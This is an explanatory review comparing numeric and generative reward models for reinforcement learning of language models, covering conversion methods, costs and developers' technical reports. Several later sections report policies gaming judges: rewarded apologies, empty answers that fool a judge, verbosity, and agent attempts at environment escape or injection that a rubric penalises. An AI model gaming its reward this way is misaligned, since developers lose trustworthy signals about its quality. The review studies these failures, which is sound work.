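One method compares each sampled answer with a single reference answer. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues have the policy write this reference by always choosing its most likely next token. The reward is the probability of the verdict token that favours the sampled answer.

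Another approach is to compare every pair of answers and count each answer's wins. If the judge's verdicts on four answers contain no cycle, the answers get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which are the rewards in the example above.

Elo ratings can replace the raw counts. Every answer starts with the same rating. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. Because the ratings account for opponents' strength, they are useful when some pairs of answers are never compared.

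A knockout tournament needs the fewest comparisons but gives little information about the losers. With eight answers, the winner has three wins, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the other four none. If the second-best answer meets the best in the first round, it gets the same reward as the worst, though this doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the winner.

The last option uses *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that the developer generates before training. The reward for a new answer is the number of anchors it beats.

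| Method | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for $m$ answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 8 | $m$ |
| Verdict probability against one reference | 8 | $m$ |
| Knockout | 7 | $m-1$ |
| Win counts, every pair | 28 | $m(m-1)/2$ |
| Elo, four opponents per answer | 32 | $4m$ |
| Win counts against 8 anchors | 64 | $8m$ |

(A call here is one judgement, without voting.)

Anchors save calls only when there are few of them. Comparing $m$ answers with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ calls, which is fewer than comparing every pair of answers only if $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$. For eight answers, the limit is three anchors.

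Comparing each answer with four random opponents, as in RRM, saves nothing in a group of eight. Eight answers form only 28 different pairs, so the 32 comparisons must repeat some of them. In a group of 32, the method needs 128 comparisons instead of 496. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, and a lay summary of *IRPM*, a 2026 paper on more efficient judges, puts it at nearly 5,000 for 100 answers.

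Win counts keep the order of the answers but lose the distances between them. If the comparisons among eight answers contain no cycles, the top answer always gets an advantage of 1.53, however far ahead it is. With numeric scores, the top advantage depends on the spread. If one answer scores far above seven others that are nearly equal, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, so a single outlier can dominate an update. Win counts prevent that, but they spread the advantages just as widely when all eight answers are equally good, and a judge such as RRM can't declare a tie.

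### A lead in ranking that nearly disappears in training

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared these conversions in August 2026. They trained numeric and generative reward models from the same 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, on the same 40,500 human preference labels from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The labels come with people's written reasons. The generative models learned to write such reasons before the verdict, while the numeric models trained on the labels alone. The comparison is unusually well matched, but the generative models got more information from each example.

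The 3B generative model clearly beat the 3B numeric one at picking the better of two answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then trained an 8B Llama policy with each reward model, using GRPO on 7,500 prompts with eight answers per prompt. The table gives results for policies that reason before they answer.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B judge | AlpacaEval2, 8B judge | MMLU-Redux, 8B judge | MATH-500, 8B judge |
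|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Numeric score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, judge without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Win counts | 36.4 | 38.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Eight anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

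AlpacaEval2 has 805 chat prompts. The score is the share of prompts on which a language model prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4, adjusted for answer length. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

On AlpacaEval2, the policy trained with the 3B generative judge beat the numeric model's policy by 0.9 points when the reward came from the verdict probability and by 5.9 points when it came from counting wins. With the 8B judge, the lead from verdict probabilities rose to 2.6 points, but that judge's policy did slightly worse than the numeric model's on the two tests with checkable answers.

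The result is probably weak because the judge reasons before giving its verdict, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. The reasoning already states the winner, so the verdict token that follows is close to certain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in a related model that judges one answer at a time. Its probabilities were below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in the remaining 11.7%. If eight answers all have a probability near 1 of beating the reference, the differences between their rewards are mostly noise, which GRPO amplifies.

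Leaving out the reasoning should spread the probabilities out again, but it isn't a reliable fix. It raised the AlpacaEval2 score by one point with the 3B judge and lowered it by 0.7 points with the 8B judge.

### Cycles, votes and the cost of the gain

If answers A, B and C form a cycle, each has one win, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. To break cycles, Wang, Zhu and colleagues have the judge vote several times on each pair. A program then accepts the results in order, from the clearest majority to the narrowest, and drops any that would complete a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2 and C beats A by 5 to 3. The first two results give the order A, B, C, so the program drops the third. With this step, the policy scored 0.6 points higher on AlpacaEval2 with the 3B judge and 1.9 points higher with the 8B judge.

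The researchers also argue that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another. This can't be true of the version that breaks cycles, because it outputs a plain ranking, in which neighbouring answers always differ by one win. The claim is more plausible for anchors, since two answers of similar quality will beat nearly the same anchors, while a much better one will beat several more. But once a policy improves enough, its answers will all beat every anchor and receive equal rewards. Since the anchors come from a fixed earlier policy, long training runs would presumably need new ones. The researchers say they fixed the anchors because anchors from the current policy would improve with it, and the same answer would earn less and less.

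The scale of the rewards also affects the results. Each win adds 0.1, and when the policy reasons before answering, an answer in the right format gets an extra 1. An answer that wins all seven comparisons but breaks the format therefore gets 0.7, less than a well-formatted answer that loses all seven. Results were stable when the reward per win was between 0.05 and 0.5 and got worse above 1. If wins were the only reward, changing their scale would not change the advantage, because the common factor would cancel out. The effect therefore probably comes from the balance between the win and format rewards.

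The paper's main result is a rise from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval2. The higher score uses eight anchors and eight votes on each comparison, for a total of 512 judgements per prompt, compared with eight for the baseline. With one vote per comparison, the anchor method scores 39.4, so the conversion itself accounts for 3.6 of the 5.5 points gained.

Even with one vote per anchor, using eight anchors takes eight times as many judgements as the baseline. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore gave the probability method the same number of calls as their own, using the 3B judge. The probability method scored 32.8 with a majority vote over repeated judgements and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while their win counts scored 36.4, so extra compute isn't the main cause of the higher score. Comparing an answer with seven different opponents may provide more information about it than comparing it repeatedly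 with one reference.

The experiments show that a generative judge's rankings train a better policy than its probabilities do. But they lack a control that also converts the numeric model's scores to ranks, which only requires sorting them. If ranks protect GRPO from outliers and uneven spacing, the numeric model might benefit from them too, so it's unclear how much of the judge's lead over that model would remain if both supplied rankings.

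The results also look better on chat than on knowledge. The policy scored 55.4 on MMLU-Redux before reinforcement learning, and no reward raised that score with one vote per comparison. AlpacaEval2 uses a language model to compare answers in pairs, so it may favour policies trained with a judge that does the same. The mathematics score was 42.0 with the numeric 8B model and 46.4 with win counts, and this gain is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

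Training with 8B judges took a total of 8.2 hours for the numeric model, 10.5 for verdict probabilities, 13.2 for win counts and 10.6 for anchors. The last two times are hard to reconcile with the number of judge calls, because anchors took less time than win counts but need 64 judgements per prompt with eight anchors, compared with 28 for win counts. The developers generate the anchors in advance, but the judge still has to compare every new answer with every anchor.

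### Training with the Reward Reasoning Model

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, using Elo ratings from RRM-32B as the rewards. The prompts came from WebInstruct, a set of questions with known answers, but the training didn't use the answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during the run. The paper presents this as evidence that judges like RRM-32B are a practical alternative to numeric models. The experiment shows that a relative, generative judge can drive reinforcement learning without an answer key, but it didn't include a numeric model for comparison.

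A second experiment used DPO, which needs no such conversion. Three judges labelled the same responses to 80,000 prompts, and the developers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, with a language model grading the responses.

| Labels from | Arena-Hard score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 18.3 | 16.7 to 20.0 |
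| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9 to 54.8 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | 52.1 to 55.7 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | 52.8 to 58.1 |

The three intervals overlap, so the order of the judges is uncertain, but each judge added more than 33 points. RRM's training data included pairs labelled by GPT-4o, so the judges aren't fully independent. A developer could get labels about as good as GPT-4o's from a 7B judge, at least for this policy and test.

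For best-of-N on MATH, choosing between a knockout and Elo ratings made little difference for RRM-7B, as for RRM-32B. RRM-7B chose a correct solution for 88.2% of problems using a knockout and 88.5% using Elo ratings. With eight votes, these figures rose to 88.7% and 88.8%.

### Training an absolute generative judge from pairs

A generative judge can also avoid the conversion by scoring one answer at a time. Training data for this is harder to find, because people have labelled many more pairs than single answers. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) trains such a judge from pairs alone.

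For each pair, the model writes four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, seeing only one answer at a time. Each critique ends in a score from 0 to 10. A critique of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected answer.

Suppose that, of the two answers about 91, the preferred answer A gets scores of 8, 9, 5 and 8, averaging 7.5, while B gets 7, 6, 8 and 3, averaging 6. The reward compares each score with the other answer's average, so the judgements that gave A a 5 and B an 8 receive −1, and the other six receive +1. GRPO then compares the four judgements of each answer with one another. When annotators marked the preferred answer as "much better", a score has to be on the correct side of the other answer's average by a full point to receive +1.

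A more obvious reward would be the Bradley-Terry probability, $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, averaged over the other side's scores. Song and colleagues tried it, and training collapsed. This reward keeps growing as the gap widens, even when every judgement already puts A ahead. Because GRPO compares the judgements of A with each other, the one with the highest score always gets the most reinforcement, and the scores drift towards 10 and 0. Bai and colleagues had the same problem with their judge for images and solved it in nearly the same way. They reward a judgement once its score is far enough from the other group's average, and a wider gap adds nothing. So the loss that works well for a numeric head is a poor reward for a generative scorer. A judge that gives most answers 10 or 0 is also of little use for GRPO, since it would produce many ties.

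Ties remain a weakness even with the better reward. The 32B version gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two judgements reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight to 0.47%.

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct with several reward models and tested it on parts of MMLU-Pro. Training with their judge raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with RRM-32B or Skywork-Reward. Their judge needed eight judgements per prompt, while RRM made 32. With four votes, their judge used about as much compute as the relative judges, and accuracy reached 56.6%. It beat RM-R1, another relative judge that reasons before its verdict, only with the four votes.

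Training a 14B policy on the judge's rewards raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 53.3% to 65.0%. This was close to the 66.6% from training on WebInstruct's answer key, even though the judge had no access to the answers and training used a quarter of the prompts. On GPQA, the judge's rewards led to slightly higher accuracy than the answer key (44.9% against 43.4%).

The paper also times a numeric model, RM-R1's method and the new judge, all built on the same 32B Qwen model and run on the same hardware:

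| Reward model | Training the reward model | Reinforcement learning | Total | Reward computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, Bradley-Terry | 21 h | 38 h | 59 h | 133 s |
| RM-R1 (generative, relative) | 60 h | 108 h | 168 h | 560 s |
| IRPM (generative, absolute) | 82 h | 47 h | 129 h | 210 s |

Scoring answers one at a time removes most of the extra time during reinforcement learning, so the new judge takes only nine hours longer than the numeric model. But the judge is the slowest of the three to train, because every pair needs eight written critiques. Reusing it for several policies makes up for the longer training, but a developer who trains only one policy still spends more than twice as long in total as with a numeric model.

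The experiments leave some doubt about whether the extra time produces a better policy. On two benchmarks, the generative judge scored 5.5 points higher than a numeric model trained on the same data. But the numeric model in the MMLU-Pro comparison is Skywork-Reward, which has a different base model and different training data. The matched numeric model appears in the timings but not in that comparison, where its result would have been the most informative.

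Bai and colleagues report that training with their absolute judge improved every image model they tried. BAGEL, for example, rose from 3.37 to 3.91 on a five-point editing benchmark. They also compared their judge with EditScore, a judge eight times its size. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of the rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with their judge and by 50.5% with EditScore. They interpret the smaller drop as a sign that their judge's rewards are more useful. Yet the two trained models scored almost the same on the same editing benchmark, at 4.52 and 4.51. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread does no harm as long as the rewards still rank the answers correctly.

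### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well how useful the model will be for best-of-N. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that scored higher on the benchmark brought larger improvements to a 13B policy's answers in mathematics and coding. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also found a strong correlation between scores on *RewardBench 2* and best-of-N results.

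Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy was useful but not sufficient for reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy could turn out much worse when it and the reward model came from different model families, such as Llama and Qwen. They conclude that choosing the top-ranked reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy.

*RRC* includes a small test of whether judges also help policies from another model family. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used their 3B Llama judges to train a Qwen policy as well as a Llama one. The numeric judge raised the Llama policy's AlpacaEval2 score by 3.1 points but the Qwen policy's by only 0.7. Win counts from the generative judge raised the scores by 9.0 and 6.1 points, respectively. Both judges helped the Qwen policy less, and the numeric judge's gain shrank by a larger proportion. This is only a hint, because each combination was run once and the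 two policies may differ in how much they can still improve.

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than best-of-N because, as noted earlier, it changes which answers the policy writes. Write the learned reward as the true value of an answer plus an error:

$$\hat r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes how training moves the policy towards regions where the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ is large and positive. A reward model can have such regions even if it is accurate on average, and a benchmark won't detect them if it includes no answers from those regions.

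Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in how they spread their scores. *SoliReward* (2025) compares two numeric reward models for generated video. One learned only from pairs with a winner, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other also learned from tied pairs, so that it would give similar videos similar scores. Their accuracy was about the same, but the second trained a better video generator. The first model had given the top videos in each group larger advantages, and the developers believe this made the generator copy accidental features of a few outliers.

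Ties matter for text as well. One part of *RewardBench 2* has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. If it scored "red" well above "green", the policy would learn to say "red" every time. Win counts from a judge that can't declare ties are weak here, because the judge has to pick "red" or "green" even if its choice is arbitrary. Arbitrary choices should average out over many groups, but a consistent preference for "red" would not.

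### How policies exploit numeric and generative rewards

Both kinds of reward model have led to failed training runs. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a learned reward model, apparently a numeric one, gave higher rewards to answers that contained apologies. The policy learned to apologise more and more, its rewards rose, and the training collapsed. A milder failure occurred in the earlier experiments with SMORM, where a policy trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model became more verbose and less helpful.

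Generative judges fail in a similar way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a run that collapsed after the policy learned to write empty answers like those described earlier. The judge accepted these answers even though it had a reference solution to check them against.

Policies can therefore still exploit judges that write out their judgements, but these cases don't show which family is easier to exploit. Each involves a different judge, policy and task, and researchers are more likely to describe a run that collapsed than one that got worse less visibly. A fair test would train policies on matched numeric and generative judges until human ratings of the policies began to fall. The *RRC* runs had matched judges, but the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, which would hide any later decline.

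The form of the reward affects how a reward model's flaw influences the model being trained. A numeric score has no upper limit, so an answer with a feature that the reward model overvalues can score far above the rest of its group. A verdict or a score out of 10 limits the reward, but dividing by the standard deviation partly undoes this. If a judge gives rewards of 0 or 1 and accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as an extreme numeric outlier. If it accepts four of the eight, each gets an advantage of only 1. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore has the most influence on hard prompts, where the judge rejects all the other answers.

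*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines how often a policy finds a judge's flaws by itself. Before training, the researchers measure how often a judge accepts each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, and how often the untrained policy writes one. They then train the policy with GRPO using only the judge's rewards. Separate detectors and a reliable checker monitor for exploitation without affecting the rewards.

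The starting policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of the 14 categories. At that rate, roughly one in 1,150 groups of eight responses would contain one. But a long training run samples many thousands of groups, and each rewarded example makes the next one more likely. Policies exploited one of the judges in all three runs, which differed only in their random seed, and exploited the model that judge was built from in one run out of three. Measurements made before training had pointed to the same difference. Because such answers are so rare at the start, a single training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise, whichever family it belongs to.

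## What developers report using at each stage of training

Developers of large models often describe their training in technical reports, which cover much larger runs than most academic experiments but seldom compare different kinds of reward model. The usual starting point is InstructGPT (2022), for which OpenAI trained a model to give each response a separate numeric score and used the scores for reinforcement learning. Since December 2025, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and others have described judges that are mostly generative.

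### Filtering data and picking the best response

Before reinforcement learning, developers fine-tune a model on example responses, which other language models often write. Filtering these examples requires a yes-or-no decision on each one, so absolute scoring suits the task. For the customer-service data in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), language models simulated 16 conversations per scenario, and a judge checked the steps and outcome of each one. The developers dropped any scenario in which all 16 conversations had succeeded or all had failed, and kept the successful conversations from the rest, which left 279,116. They also built a set of database queries and filtered it with syntax checkers and five language-model critics.

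A developer can also use best-of-N to build training data. For each chat prompt in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several responses from Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and had a generative reward model select the best. In some longer conversations, NVIDIA put lower-ranked responses in the earlier turns and trained its own model only on the final response, so that it would learn to recover from a poor start.

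NVIDIA trained a smaller policy to choose the best of several candidate solutions itself. The fine-tuning data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) included maths and coding problems with candidate solutions, followed by written reasoning that ended in a choice. This trains the policy as a listwise generative judge as well as a problem solver.

### Labelling pairs for DPO

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes labeling pairs for DPO with absolute ratings from a judge that sees one response at a time. Under the main prompt, the judge writes a brief justification in Japanese and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. The judge must not lower a rating because the reasoning is short, since the model being trained can run at several levels of reasoning effort. One data source has a separate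 prompt for judging safety.

Girrbach and colleagues found that ten-point ratings often tie, but ties may do little harm here because a developer can leave tied pairs out. Results from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, suggest that close pairs are of little use anyway. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 first tried to improve the preference data from its previous model by having better models write the responses, but this brought no gain. The better models may have improved both responses in a pair, which would leave DPO with no more contrast to learn from. Pairs selected for a large difference between the preferred and rejected responses did significantly better than the old data.

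The Olmo developers also controlled response length during DPO because their unfiltered preference data favoured long responses. This lowered benchmark scores after DPO but produced a stronger model after reinforcement learning. A developer who compared labelling methods by testing only the DPO model could therefore have picked the wrong labelling method.

### A judge that reads two responses and scores both

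Scoring is harder in reinforcement learning, because every response in a group needs a reward, even when it is close to the others. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA uses a judge that combines features of both scoring schemes. The judge reads a conversation and two responses, and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each response. It then gives each one a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

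The developers trained this judge with GRPO, starting from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the predicted helpfulness scores, $P_r$ is the predicted ranking, and $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_r$ are the labels, the judge's own reward is

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|$$

Here $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 4 for answer A, 2 for answer B and 2 for the ranking. A judgement of 4, 3 and 3 earns −2 under NVIDIA's rule because it understates the gap between the answers. It still puts A ahead, so it would have earned the full +1 under the rules used to train RRM and DeepSeek-GRM.

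The policy generates 16 responses per prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so the developers arrange the responses in a circle and compare each one only with the next. This takes 16 judgements per prompt, or 2,048 for each batch of 128 prompts. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

Each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other. If the judge adds 0.3 to whichever response comes first, every response gets that bonus once, so this constant bias cancels out. But the comparisons don't show which verdicts would change if the order were reversed, because each response faces a different opponent in each one.

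Win counts from so few comparisons would be a poor basis for a reward. A good response compared only with two better ones would get no wins. The separate helpfulness scores avoid this because that response can still get a 4 in both comparisons. In practice, most of the reward therefore comes from scores for individual responses, although the judge sees another response when it assigns them.

The ranking affects the policy's reward only when the two scores tie. In a tie, the first response gains $3.5 - s_r$, where $s_r$ is the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. Two scores of 4 with a ranking of 3 become 4.5 and 3.5. With a ranking of 2, they become 5.5 and 2.5. That gap is three times the gap between untied scores of 4 and 3, and 5.5 is above the top of the scale. Because the ranking is a whole number, the rule always breaks the tie, even between equally good responses.

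NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same judge recipe but compares all pairs of responses, which is meant to give a higher-quality training signal. For a group of 16, this would take 7.5 times as many judgements as comparing them in a circle.

As a side effect of training, the Nano policy's responses grew longer, mostly in the hidden reasoning that precedes the answer. The judge saw only the answers, so the developers don't regard this as reward hacking. They added a correction that compares lengths within each group. The correction gives the response with the shortest reasoning 0.5 points more than the one with the longest, regardless of how much they differ in length, and the same rule applies to the answers. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each earn another 0.5 points if the response's base reward is in the top fifth of its group. These adjustments are large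 on a scale from 1 to 5. The developers report that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

### Principles, and a larger judge

For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA trained the judge to follow written principles so that developers could guide the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. For Nano, NVIDIA had used a judge only in a separate stage for human preferences. It used the Super judge throughout the main reinforcement-learning stage, alongside maths, code and other tasks with checkable results, and again in a final stage.

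*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reasoning generative judges reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so the developers built a new judge from the Ultra model and trained it on more data.

When given several principles, this judge writes two scores and a ranking for each one, then an overall judgement. The developers use only the overall scores as rewards. After each round of training, they tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and collected data aimed at its weaknesses. They could then change the principles for the next round without retraining the judge, which is a practical advantage over a numeric model that has learned one fixed standard of quality.

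### Rubrics: criteria written for one prompt

A *rubric* lists criteria for responses to a particular prompt, whereas a principle can apply to many prompts. Usually, a generative judge checks one response against each criterion, and a program converts the results into a number. This is absolute scoring against a standard fixed in advance.

A rubric for the question about 91 might have four criteria: the response says that 91 isn't prime, gives the factors 7 and 13, explains what a prime number is, and avoids false statements. Answer A ("No. 91 is 7 times 13") meets three of them and gets 0.75. Answer C ("No, it isn't prime") gets 0.5, and answer B, which claims that 91 is prime, gets 0. All three are scored on the same criteria, a condition that improved absolute judging in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. But four yes-or-no criteria allow only five different rewards, so a group of 16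 responses must contain ties. Qualities the rubric omits, such as a friendly tone, don't affect the reward.

*Nemotron 3 Super* uses predetermined rubrics for training on complex instructions. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a research study rather than an account of how NVIDIA built the model, shows how a rubric can also discourage harmful shortcuts. In its tasks with software tools, the reward is the share of required criteria met, minus a penalty for forbidden content. If the model makes a forbidden change to its environment or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

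$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

where $c$ is presumably the share of criteria met. A response that meets four of five criteria would normally get 0.8. If the model also deletes a file it should have kept, the reward falls to −0.05. Even a response that meets every criterion gets 0 after such a change, no more than one that accomplishes nothing. An attempt to reach the system behind the test environment, or to inject instructions, gets −0.25 however much of the task the model completed. A program could check some of these items, such as whether a file still exists, so a rubric reward need not depend entirely on a judge's reading.

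### A policy that judges its own responses

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces numeric reward models altogether. For tasks that rules or test cases can't easily check, DeepSeek's developers prepared training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to evaluate the policy's responses. The same network is both policy and judge, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles, so the judge can draw on the reasoning ability that the policy acquires.

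The developers say that this makes the scoring highly robust and that a small, diverse set of human annotations is enough. In describing the method, they don't compare it with the numeric models it replaced. They also don't say whether the judge scores responses one at a time or together, or how they decide that a judgement is correct.

The design has some support from Malik and colleagues, who found that training could go badly wrong when the policy and the reward model came from different model families. Here they are the same network. But a policy that judges itself may miss its own mistakes. If the network has wrongly learned that 91 is prime, it may write answer B and then approve it. A rubric that includes the factors 7 and 13 would catch that mistake, so the written criteria probably matter more in this design than with an independent judge. The judge also changes during training,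 so it may come to favour different responses.

### Combining numeric and generative rewards

*GLM-5* (2026) describes Zhipu AI's hybrid reward system for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play, which uses rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. The outcome reward models, which appear to output numbers, give low-variance scores and train efficiently, but a policy can exploit them more easily than the generative models, whose scores vary more. The developers blend the signals to offset these weaknesses.

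Blending the two scores can weaken an exploit without removing it. Suppose that padding a response raises its numeric score by 2 and lowers its generative score by 0.5. With equal weights, padding still raises the blended score by 0.75, so the policy will learn to pad. The outcome depends heavily on the weights and the scales, since an unbounded numeric score can outweigh a rating from 1 to 5. The developers' description of the system doesn't give the weights or the scales. The developers also added responses written by human experts after noticing that training only on model-written text leads to a verbose and formulaic style.

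Another way to combine the two families is *routing*, in which a numeric model scores every pair and a generative judge evaluates only the uncertain ones. For the answers about 91, scores of 1.8 and −0.6 imply a 92% probability that A is better, so the system would accept the numeric result. For two poems with scores of 5.1 and 4.9, the probability is only 55%, so the pair would go to the generative judge. If a written judgement takes 300 times as much compute as a numeric one and a tenth of the pairs go to the judge, the average compute per pair is 31 times that of a numeric judgement instead of 300 times.

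Routing works only if the numeric model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. A policy that has learned to exploit the numeric model produces responses that receive high scores with high confidence, so they would never reach the judge. Routing should therefore be safer for labelling a fixed dataset than for reinforcement learning, unless the developer also sends the judge a random sample of confident cases.

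The table compares the judges that these developers report using for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks.

| Report | Output and scoring | Stage | Reward for each response | Stated reason | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Generative; reads two responses, scores both | Separate preference stage | Average of two scores, adjusted for length | Generalises better than Bradley-Terry models, less reward hacking | How a numeric judge would have done |
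| *Nemotron 3 Super* | As in Nano, with principles | Main stage and a final preference stage | Similar to Nano | Guides behaviour on safety and identity | How it pairs the responses |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | As in Super, with a larger judge | Training of a chat specialist | Overall score after any separate principles | Capable policies exploit weaker judges | How it pairs the responses |
| *GLM-5* | Rules, apparently numeric models, and generative models; scoring scheme not given | General reinforcement learning | Blend of the signals | Balances precision, efficiency and robustness | Weights and scales |
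| *DeepSeek-V4* | Generative; scoring scheme not given | Training of specialists | Judge's evaluation, guided by rubrics | Robust scoring with few human annotations | How the judge learns which judgements are correct |

### Judges in evaluation

Developers also use generative judges to test the finished model. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, GPT-4.1 grades the answers to the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The training judge came from Qwen, so a policy that learned to exploit a quirk in that judge won't necessarily fool GPT-4.1, although both may prefer the same styles. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the developers value their judge's ability to follow different principles in both training and evaluation. Using one judge for both is risky because a policy that had learned to fool it would appear to improve.

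NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) shows how an evaluation can hide such a problem. Its developers trained policies with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same reinforcement-learning recipe, and tested them on Arena-Hard. With the 7B reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on whether the test corrected for style, and much of its apparent gain seems to have come from longer responses. With the 72B model, response lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy scored highest after the correction.

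### Why adoption doesn't prove that a judge is better

The Nemotron-Cascade experiment is valuable because it changes only the reward model and measures the resulting policy. The larger reward model also raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 3% over the 7B one, while coding results differed by less than 1%. But the experiment varied the reward model's size, and most reports that favour generative judges include no similar test comparing them with discriminative models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites three earlier papers, including the one on RM-R1, for the claim that generative judges generalise better. Its own results show that a 235-billion-parameter judge can supply rewards for a 30-billion-parameter policy, but not that a numeric model of the same size would have done worse.

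The judges also influence the final models only indirectly. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each trained more than ten specialist models, then taught a single model to imitate them all. In this last step, called *on-policy distillation*, the model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. A good score for the final model therefore reflects the specialists, their data and the distillation as well as any reward model.

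*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithms after pretraining and attributes essentially all the observed gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks. If that is right, a developer who copied only DeepSeek's judge would miss most of the benefit.

Four of the reports that describe generative judges in reinforcement learning come from NVIDIA and build on the same recipe, so they don't count as four independent decisions. The reports also come from developers that release their models openly, so they don't show what other companies use.

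Some developers have compared the two families directly in their own pipelines. In *SHE* (2025), a paper on the relevance of shopping search results, adding a numeric reward model raised the main accuracy measure from 77.04 to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66. The test used about 13,000 examples of real search data. The 0.35-point difference is small, but the developers also found the numeric model's mistakes harder to correct because they couldn't find out why it gave the scores it did.
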